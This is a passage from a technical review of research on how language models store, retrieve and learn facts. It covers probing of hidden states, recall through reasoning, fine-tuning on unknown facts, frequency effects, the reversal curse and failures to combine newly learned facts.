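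A model could also answer the multiple-choice question correctly using only the original direction, because once the options include "Love and Money", it can start from each band and recall who played bass in it. The result is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weaker evidence that it has stored it in both directions.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording in 104 comparisons between the formal and everyday versions of the questions. By contrast, Jang and colleagues' small model scored 0% on its newly learned capitals when the prompt was a list entry. The models Calderon and colleagues tested are newer and far larger, and their training data probably included the Wikipedia facts in many forms. The comparisons also concern overall success rates, so they could miss a wording that helps with some facts and hurts with others.

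### Answers that models rank first but never generate

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for stored facts in a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes when predicting the next token. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the hidden state for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. They drew the training examples from up to 2,000 questions per model and kept these separate from the test questions so that the probe could not learn the test facts during training.

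They then measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer got the higher score. For the Volvo B58, Gemma-2-9B's candidates were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Generation probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. On average across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

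The probe also found facts that sampling had missed. For 56% of questions, 1,000 samples contained no correct answer, so the researchers manually added the database's answer to the candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe then ranked this answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only answers that the model had less than a 1% probability of generating. So of the questions that would be classed as unknown after 1,000 samples, between one in eight and one in six may concern a fact the model has encoded.

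Some of these may be due to chance. With four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo question, random scores would rank the added answer first one time in five, so the result is most convincing for questions with many candidates.

Researchers also disagree about whether probes find knowledge that a model's outputs don't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most of the knowledge that probes find is already visible in the output logits. In a test with exact labels, the difference between a model's logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid cases above invalid ones with scores of 0.887 to 0.980. Using a probe raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

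This does not refute *Inside-Out*, because its probe beat P(True), a measure of the same kind, for every model and relation. The critique also found that ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat probes on new data, which is harder to answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on right answers that matched the database's wording and on wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd text. The answers they later added by hand came from the same database. If the probe had partly learned to recognise database-style names, it would rank the added answers too high and the 9% would be an overestimate, though a better probe might also find more.

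### Recall through thinking

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of the facts the models had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored.

When allowed to think, most of the models trained to do so became more consistent, giving the right answer in most or all of their attempts to more questions. This suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, a possibility the researchers considered. More variety would make at least one of eight answers more likely to be right by chance, but correct answers would remain occasional. The larger Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. A base model has no such training either,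 so thinking is probably a poor way to find out what it has encoded.

*Thinking to Recall* examines where the gain comes from, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In some cases, turning it on nearly doubled pass@k.

To test whether extra computation helps regardless of content, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a sample of EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the number of tokens mattered, not just the reasoning mode. But the filler never did as well as real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified its benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

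Much of the remaining gain came from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla, but with a list of the first nine kings it correctly named Birendra. (The list also turns the question into "who came next?", which may simply be easier.)

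Thinking can lead a model to a wrong answer when the related facts it generates are false. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

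### Answers that a model stops giving after SFT

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose access to facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with responses that gave the correct option and an explanation. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the share of the model's answers that exactly matched an accepted one fell from 65.0% to 44.0% after training. But its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice exam questions rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%.

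Those two tests cover different facts, so the researchers also asked a set of trivia questions in both forms. When the model had to produce the answer, exact matches fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. They call this factual access failure, because the model can still pick out facts it no longer generates.

Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 300 trivia questions that the base model had answered correctly but the fine-tuned model had not. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. For example, the model might begin with the right answer and then add an explanation, which exact-match scoring rejects. When the researchers put four solved examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 90% of the 300 questions, all of which would have looked forgotten from the original scores.

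In *Inside-Out*, which involved no such change in style, Gekhman and colleagues estimated from a manual check that exact match marked only 19–40% of the correct answers as correct, depending on the relation.

The medical experiment probably overstates how well multiple-choice performance survives SFT, because its training data consisted of multiple-choice questions. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 64.8% to 49.0% after the same training. The explanations in the training data may also have encouraged the long answers. A model fine-tuned on short factual answers, as in SliCK's original study, is less likely to develop this habit.

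### Testing a fact that sampling did not find

A researcher who has labelled the Benedict fact Unknown can try several further tests before concluding that the base model lacks it.

The most direct test is to give the model a source-like context, such as an encyclopedia article on Benedict that breaks off just before the county's name. This suits a base model well because it was trained to continue text. But if the passage mentions Minnesota or a nearby lake, the model may infer the county. The researcher can check for this by replacing Benedict with an invented town. If the model still continues with "Hubbard County", the passage is supplying the answer. A failure is not conclusive either, because the model may have learned the fact from a very different text.

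Rewording the question takes less work and is especially worthwhile for small models. Reversing the question works only if the reversed version has a single answer, so asking which town is in Hubbard County would not work, because the county contains more than one. Each new wording, like each extra sample, gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so one correct answer is not enough to show that the model knows the fact.

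Multiple choice lets a model guess, as the OLMo 2 models did in *LUMOS*, and asking again doesn't help if the model always favours the same option for an irrelevant reason. A wrong choice can also mislead, because the model's hidden states may still indicate the right option. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained on hidden states identified the right option more often than the models chose it.

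A researcher can also supply the first token of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors of 16 open models on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy. But the correct token also gives the model information. Given "Hubbard", the model could add "County" without knowing anything about Benedict.

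Sok and colleagues acknowledge that fixing an error with a cue doesn't prove the model had encoded the fact. The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the right token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Corrections in the first group are better evidence that the model had encoded the fact but failed to recall it. In the second group, the cue may have supplied most of the answer.

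Thinking before answering helps mainly models that were trained to do it, and a correct answer may be inferred from other facts. A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing, because *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* finds that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that further training can improve their recall.

All these tests also need to be run on facts the model cannot have learned, such as invented ones or events after its training. Suppose 15% of the Unknown facts pass a test, but so do 10% of comparable invented facts. If the model always passes on facts it has encoded and otherwise guesses right 10% of the time, it has encoded only about 6% of the Unknown facts.

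## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts teach them?

Published results on fine-tuning a base model on facts it very probably lacks, then testing it on them, look contradictory. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model had learned few of the unknown facts by the time its scores on other questions peaked. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* reports that five times as much training made almost no difference. Kaplan and colleagues, however, taught a small model a million new facts without error.

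### A fixed dataset with a varying share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues wanted to vary only the number of unknown facts in the training data. They picked 12 of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions at random, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels, and labelled all the training questions with SliCK. They then built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of Unknown questions, those whose answers the base model had never produced, from 0 to 100%. Each relation made up the same share of every set, so a set with more unknown facts didn't also have more questions about, say, record labels.

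They used real facts, although invented ones would certainly have been new to the model. An invented person's birthplace is an unusual kind of new fact, because most new facts are about subjects that already appear in the model's training data. A false birthplace for a real person causes a different problem. If the model has already learned that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, training it to answer "London" tests whether it can replace a fact rather than add one.

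The researchers updated all the parameters of PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00001. After every epoch they measured accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions used to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. Developers often keep the model from that point, a practice called early stopping.

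At the early-stopping point, the model correctly answered most of its Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, whatever the mixture. By epoch 50 it answered all of them, but its accuracy on other facts had fallen.

The comparison with Known examples makes the learning look slower than it might by another standard, because the base model can already answer Known questions once it has seen the format. Accuracy on these examples therefore mostly reflects how fast the model picks up the format. In the earlier illustration, "Ernest" is already the top answer, while the log-odds of "Hubbard" have to rise by about 7 to reach even odds. Any method of teaching facts would show some gap between Known and Unknown examples.

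The development questions used for early stopping concern other facts, so a model can't improve on them by learning where Benedict is. Early stopping therefore picks the epoch at which the model best uses the knowledge it already has. A developer who wanted to teach the model the 3,071 new facts, and scored it on those, would have kept training.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measures learning speed more informatively by following each fact separately. It uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's death after treatment. Here the event is the model learning a fact. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of facts a model has not yet learned after a given amount of training. A Cox model estimates how much a feature of a fact, such as a trace of it in the base model, speeds up or delays its learning.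 The facts link terms in an ontology (a standardised vocabulary) to their identifiers. The study also separates improvement on facts in the training set from improvement on other facts, and counts the facts the model loses during training.

### From two epochs to ten

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* tests whether more epochs can fill gaps in a base model's knowledge. It compares 2 and 10 epochs of SFT on four professional datasets and reports a "learn rate" for each.

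| Dataset | Field | Learn rate, 2 epochs | Learn rate, 10 epochs | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 65.3% | 66.8% | 1.2 |
| LegalBench | Law | 62.5% | 63.8% | 1.0 |
| TechFAQ | Information technology | 68.1% | 69.5% | 1.4 |
| FinanceBench | Finance | 63.8% | 65.4% | 1.1 |

The paper concludes that the gaps have a certain "unlearnability" and that developers have to fill them before SFT, through continued pre-training.

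The learn rate is hard to interpret because the paper describes it only as the "coverage rate of knowledge blind spots" and gives no formula. If the rate counts only facts that the base model lacked, then two epochs of SFT had already filled 65.3% of the model's gaps on MedQA, a success that is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If it counts all training examples, the model may have known most of the 65.3% beforehand, and the figure is weak evidence of how many gaps SFT filled.

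The change in the rate is easier to interpret than its level. On MedQA, 34.7% was left to learn after two epochs, and eight more epochs raised the rate by 1.5 points, or about 4% of the remainder. The fraction is almost the same for the other three datasets. The extra training therefore did very little, regardless of exactly what the rate measures.

This doesn't show that the remaining examples are unlearnable. Gekhman and colleagues' model reached its early-stopping point at about ten epochs and learned most of its unknown facts after that. The comparison doesn't name the model or give the learning rate, so it's unclear how much training the eight extra epochs provided. Some of the remaining examples may also contradict one another, a problem that the paper documents and that more epochs won't fix.

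### Near-complete learning of new facts

Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Their training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from EntityQuestions. After training converged, the model answered 94.6% of the Unknown training questions correctly.

The order of learning matched the earlier experiment. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the known facts. Its accuracy on the unknown facts rose after that. The same two stages appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The studies therefore agree on which facts come first but disagree on how far learning goes.

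Kaplan and colleagues' second experiment ruled out the possibility that training had only strengthened weak memories of some of the 8,000 facts. They invented between 1,000 and 1 million places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned 100% of these facts at every scale, and it could not have learned the pairings from its pre-training text.

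A model with 1.5 billion parameters has ample room to store a million facts whose answers are countries. With about 200 possible countries, each answer takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, so a million answers take just under a megabyte. Facts with longer or less predictable answers would take more space.

Learning also depended on which parameters the researchers trained. Each layer of these models consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward networks of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the model learned 94.1% of the Unknown facts, almost as many as with full training. When they trained only the attention parts, it learned 1.0% but answered 94.6% of the known training questions. A model can thus learn the format of its fine-tuning data while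 learning almost none of the new facts.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged, also reached about 95%, but more slowly. A penalty on changing the parameters that mattered most for known facts did not affect learning at moderate strength, but at high strength it cut the share of Unknown facts learned to 44.4%. So a converged model can still lack many of its training facts if the training method keeps its parameters from changing much.

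### How the results fit together

The studies used very different amounts and kinds of training.

| | Gekhman and colleagues | *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 6,142 | 5,621 to 12,873 per dataset | 16,000 |
| Epochs | 5–10 with early stopping, 50 in full | 2 and 10 | Up to 50 |
| Updates per epoch | 48 | Not given | 1,000 |
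| Learning rate | 0.00001 | Not given | 0.00005 |
| Typical answer | A name or short phrase | Free-form text | A name |
| Result for unknown facts | Few learned with early stopping, all by epoch 50 | Learn rate up by 1.3 to 1.6 points | 95% of real facts, 100% of invented ones |

Repetition explains much of the difference. Each epoch shows the model every fact once, in the same words. With early stopping, the model in the first study had seen each fact 5 to 10 times, and the longer runs in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* also stopped at 10 epochs. The runs in which models learned nearly all the facts lasted far longer.

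Epochs are a poor unit for comparing studies because the parameters can change by different amounts in each epoch. Gekhman and colleagues processed 128 examples per update, or 48 updates per epoch and 2,400 in the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues processed 16 examples per update, so their model passed 2,400 updates during its third epoch. Their learning rate was also five times as high, and each example made up 1/16 of its batch instead of 1/128. Under the simplest form of gradient descent, one appearance of a fact would therefore move the parameters $5 \times 8 = 40$ times as far. The true ratio will differ because the models are different and common training algorithms rescale their updates, but the difference is large enough to matter when comparing the studies.

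Kaplan and colleagues chose their learning rate partly for how quickly the model learned unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiment with rates ten times higher and ten times lower and report that their conclusions held. A higher rate probably lets a model learn unknown facts in fewer epochs, though still more slowly than known ones.

The answers in Kaplan and colleagues' later study were also easier. For three of its four relations, the answer is a country or a language, and for the fourth it is a capital. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, only about one question in eight had a country as its answer, while nearly two in five were about whom someone married or where something was founded. To learn that Bergadena is in Greece, a model has to connect a new name to an answer it already produces fluently, but a spouse's name may be a sequence of tokens the model has rarely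 or never produced.

Longer answers dilute the fact further. The token that carries the fact is one of only a few in "Hubbard County", but one of 100 in a 100-token explanation, where the other 99 also contribute to the update. If training averages the loss over tokens, as it often does, the fact's token gets 1% of the weight. This could explain part of the small gain on the professional datasets, but none of the three studies varied answer length on its own.

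Finally, the high scores come from an easy test. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues both count a training fact as learned if the model gives the trained answer to the trained question. Jang and colleagues' small model passed a similar test but failed completely on a differently worded prompt. The 95% and 100% figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how well the models could use their new facts.

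### A gap made on purpose

Research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models provides separate evidence on whether fine-tuning teaches unknown facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents about a sensitive area of biology. They hoped this would make it hard for anyone who later obtained a filtered model to restore the knowledge. The design is especially useful here because the researchers created the knowledge gap themselves and didn't have to infer it from wrong answers.

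They tested the models on 868 four-option questions, after dropping those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one of the filtered models 33.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The filtered model might have scored lower only because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions, so the researchers fine-tuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice items from the training data of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Both scores rose by about 2 points, to 45.6% and 35.8%, which left the gap just under 10 points.

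O'Brien and colleagues had filtered the sensitive topic out of the 98,764 items, so they were not trying to teach the missing facts. Their result still shows that extensive practice with questions and answers can't make up for knowledge that pre-training left out. When a model does have the knowledge, a few solved examples can be enough to bring it out, as with the medical model of Chen, Wang and colleagues.

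In a closer test, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing topic, using 305 million tokens, counting two passes through the documents, and about 10,000 updates. The filtered models were still hard to teach. The researchers report that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pre-training.

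The conditions were nearly the opposite of those in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. The model read each document twice rather than dozens of times, and the test questions did not repeat the training text. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pre-training. The weak learning here is therefore consistent with the perfect recall of a million short facts in those experiments. The comparison is limited because the fine-tuning data was running text, whereas SFT normally uses prompts with answers, and because a score for a whole topic can't show whether the model learned a particular fact in the text.

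### Commercial services and larger models

Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's paid service, without handling its parameters. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested five models through the services OpenAI and Google offered at the time. Some of the training material was new to the models, such as recent news and profiles of new people. The rest updated information they might already have learned, such as medical guidelines and code frameworks.

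GPT-4o mini learned the most, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn neither the new material nor the updates. Wu and colleagues conclude that these fine-tuning services were not a reliable way to add knowledge.

GPT-4o mini is the smaller version of GPT-4o, so the larger model was not the better learner here. The reason may be the fine-tuning service rather than the model. Customers control only a few settings, and a provider may update only some of the parameters or use a cautious learning rate. Such choices can matter a lot. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention parameters, the model learned the task but only 1% of the new facts. All five commercial models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Customers of a current service would have to test it on their own facts.

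The open-model results come from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with Kaplan and colleagues' largest at 8 billion, so they may not hold at the scale of today's leading systems. A much larger model might need fewer repetitions, or might connect a new fact to more of what it already knows.

### Which kind of teaching fails

SFT can teach a model to give the trained answer to the trained question, even when the base model had no knowledge of the fact. The clearest successes used short answers, many repetitions and training that updated the feed-forward layers. Even this narrow kind of learning fails if the developer trains for only a few epochs at a low learning rate, or restricts which parameters can change.

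More broadly, a model can fail to use the facts it learns. It may not recall a fact it was trained on in a single wording when a user asks about it differently. Jang and colleagues found that more epochs on that wording don't necessarily help. Shi's models, trained on several paraphrases, recalled nearly all their new facts but still did poorly on questions that required one more reasoning step.

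If a developer adds the Benedict question to an ordinary fine-tuning set and trains for three epochs at a low learning rate, the model will most likely still place the town in Louisiana or Texas. After 50 epochs, it will probably answer "Hubbard County" to that question, but it may still fail to name the county when someone phrases the question differently.

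## Why are new facts slow to learn and hard to use?

A model can use facts from pre-training much more freely than facts from SFT, although it learns both with the same loss. One likely reason is that most of the facts it retains from pre-training appeared many times and in many forms in the data.

### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pre-training documents relevant to each question in a large trivia set. They called a document relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

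These counts overstate how often the fact appears in the text. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. A fact with ten relevant documents may therefore appear in only three or four of them.

People who could read the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly by training one 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large web dataset and another on the same data without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both did poorly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents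 in the training data itself affects accuracy.

The exact figures are out of date for leading models. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded nearly all the tested facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages. How often a fact appears in the training data still matters much more for whether small models encode it than for whether leading models do.

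### Learning and forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a single exposure to a passage in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pre-training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either in identical words or in paraphrase.

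Each appearance quickly raised the probability of the fact, which then sank as training moved on to other text. The model learned a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ updates after its peak, the decline roughly follows

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

where $a$ is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore loses about as much between updates 10 and 100 as between updates 100 and 1,000, until nothing is left.

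Repeating a passage word for word gave larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot the verbatim passages faster in seven of nine comparisons. By the end of the experiment, the two kinds of passage had raised the probability by similar amounts.

Chang and colleagues extrapolate from these curves to hypothesize a "learnability threshold". Under this hypothesis, if a fact appears too rarely, the model forgets each exposure before the next and never learns the fact, however long pre-training continues at that frequency.

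SFT runs probably stay well within any such threshold, because each example repeats every epoch, and an epoch took at most 1,000 updates in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues. The number of exposures is a bigger constraint. In three epochs, the model is trained on the Benedict fact three times, always in the same words, whereas pre-training data may contain a well-known fact thousands of times in different words.

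However, each exposure to a fact may raise its probability more in SFT than in pretraining. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure raised the probability more, but the model also forgot faster. SFT batches are often smaller still, so a fact learned in SFT may fade quickly if the developer then trains the model on something else.

### What happens before a model learns individual facts

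Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked the learning process from start to finish in small models, mostly with 44 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birthplace, university and employer, and the wording changed every time. The researchers tested the models on new sentences about the same people.

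The models first learned what kinds of answers were possible, for instance that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Their performance then stalled at the level of a model with no information about any individual. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model gives the answer. Without these patterns, the correction for a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns of a model that had passed the plateau and supplied them to a new model throughout its training, and the new model had no plateau.

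A base model already has such patterns from pre-training, so the plateau can't explain why SFT is slow. Zucchet and colleagues suggest it is slow because a trained model makes confident guesses about people it has never seen. Suppose the model gives 90% of the probability to one wrong city and divides the rest equally among the other 799. The right city then starts at about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 800 for a model that knows only the list of cities. Fine-tuning has to undo the wrong guess as well as teach the right answer.

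Models fine-tuned on new people learned very little about them in the first few hundred updates, and learning picked up only with longer training. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new facts by changing only its feed-forward networks. There is evidence for the slow start in both small and larger models, but the evidence that overconfidence plays a role comes mainly from this artificial setting.

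### Why one wording is not enough

A model can memorise a text through repetition and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one biography, which gave their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. After hundreds of passes over the biographies, the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy.

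The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%. Larger models and more passes did not solve the problem, but varying the biographies did:

| Biographies in pre-training | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
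| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, facts in shuffled order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. With one biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer from the model's hidden state until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole string of earlier facts, such as a birth date and a university, rather than to the name, so a question containing only the name was not enough to retrieve it. Birth dates, which always came directly after the name, were the easiest facts to extract, at 33%. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

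This failure should be milder in SFT because a question usually puts the subject close to the answer. For example, "Where is Benedict located?" contains no earlier facts for the model to rely on.

A model that memorises text word for word can still become able to answer some questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li also concluded that such a model may never become able to do so, but later work shows that this is too strong. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise pairs of invented names with a meaningless symbol between them. The symbol stood for a relation, such as "mother", but nothing in this stage told the model which one. After 20 epochs, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs.

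The researchers then trained the model for one epoch on half of the pairs, using a single ordinary wording per relation. Accuracy on the other half rose to 76%. More memorisation beforehand helped, at least for facts about who wrote what. After 3 epochs of memorisation, the model later answered 35% of newly worded questions correctly, and after 10 epochs it answered 98% correctly.

The model had already learned ordinary language about mothers and authors, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained only on biographies. Its training text also presented each fact as two names side by side, without other facts in between. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, though neither study isolates their effects.

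Not every fact needs its own paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, their models also became much better at answering questions about the rest. Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals shows the same effect. It also shows that the variety in a small model's ordinary pre-training does not reliably make every new fact usable.

### Facts learned in one direction

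Even many paraphrases don't help if they all present the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, which always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

When the description came first in training, the largest model supplied the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the correct description 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. In the reverse direction, accuracy was 0.1% and 0%, respectively, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

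Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because few texts mention Tom Cruise's mother before her son and the researchers could not inspect the training data. When the original statement was in its prompt, GPT-4 could infer the reverse.

A simple explanation is that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" raises the probability of the description after the name, but doesn't train the model to produce the name after the description. SFT is even more one-sided because only the response counts towards the loss, so in the Benedict example the model is never trained to produce "Benedict" at all.

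Researchers at first suspected an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right. Several later results count against that:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on a reversed version that kept names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.
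- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts. The models developed an internal structure that let them infer reverse facts they had not seen.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

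A model may score better on reversal without having a single record of the fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) compared training methods that improve reversal and found that they work only if training explicitly makes the model predict the source entity, here the name. Their probes suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries.

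The problem is now much smaller in leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that GPT-5's 9-point disadvantage on reversed questions shrank to 2 points when the model reasoned before answering. But the training text may well have stated many of those facts in both directions.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

A developer can add paraphrases and reversed questions, but can't write an example for every conclusion that follows from a fact. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can combine new facts. They found that models use new facts less accurately than they recall them, and also start to use them later, which they called the Knowing–Using Gap.

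The facts came from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models answered only 4–6% of the questions about them correctly. The researchers used two tasks:

- **Chaining** requires the answer to one fact in order to look up another. The model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asks which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.
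- **Intersection** asks what two subjects have in common. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that it also carries Propiolactone, along with irrelevant facts such as a side effect. The test asks which protein carries both drugs.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models on about 1,000 facts at a time for 50 epochs, with LoRA. On the biomedical facts, they obtained these accuracies:

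| Model | Recall of trained facts | Intersection | Chaining | Chaining with the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 79.3% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 79.8% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 77.4% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 81.5% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 79.5% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

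On the academic facts, recall was 97–99%, but chaining accuracy was only 5–8%. Intersection scores are high partly because the task is easy to pass without combining facts. A model that has learned "ALB" as the answer for either drug can repeat it.

Dai and colleagues measured the delay in separate experiments in which a model learned only the facts for one question. With LoRA, the models memorised the facts in about 10 epochs. When they also learned to answer the chaining question reliably, they needed another five or six epochs. Their final chaining accuracy was 30–33%. When the researchers updated all the parameters, two Qwen models reached about 60%, but two Llama models stayed near 30%. The grading was more lenient than in the main experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

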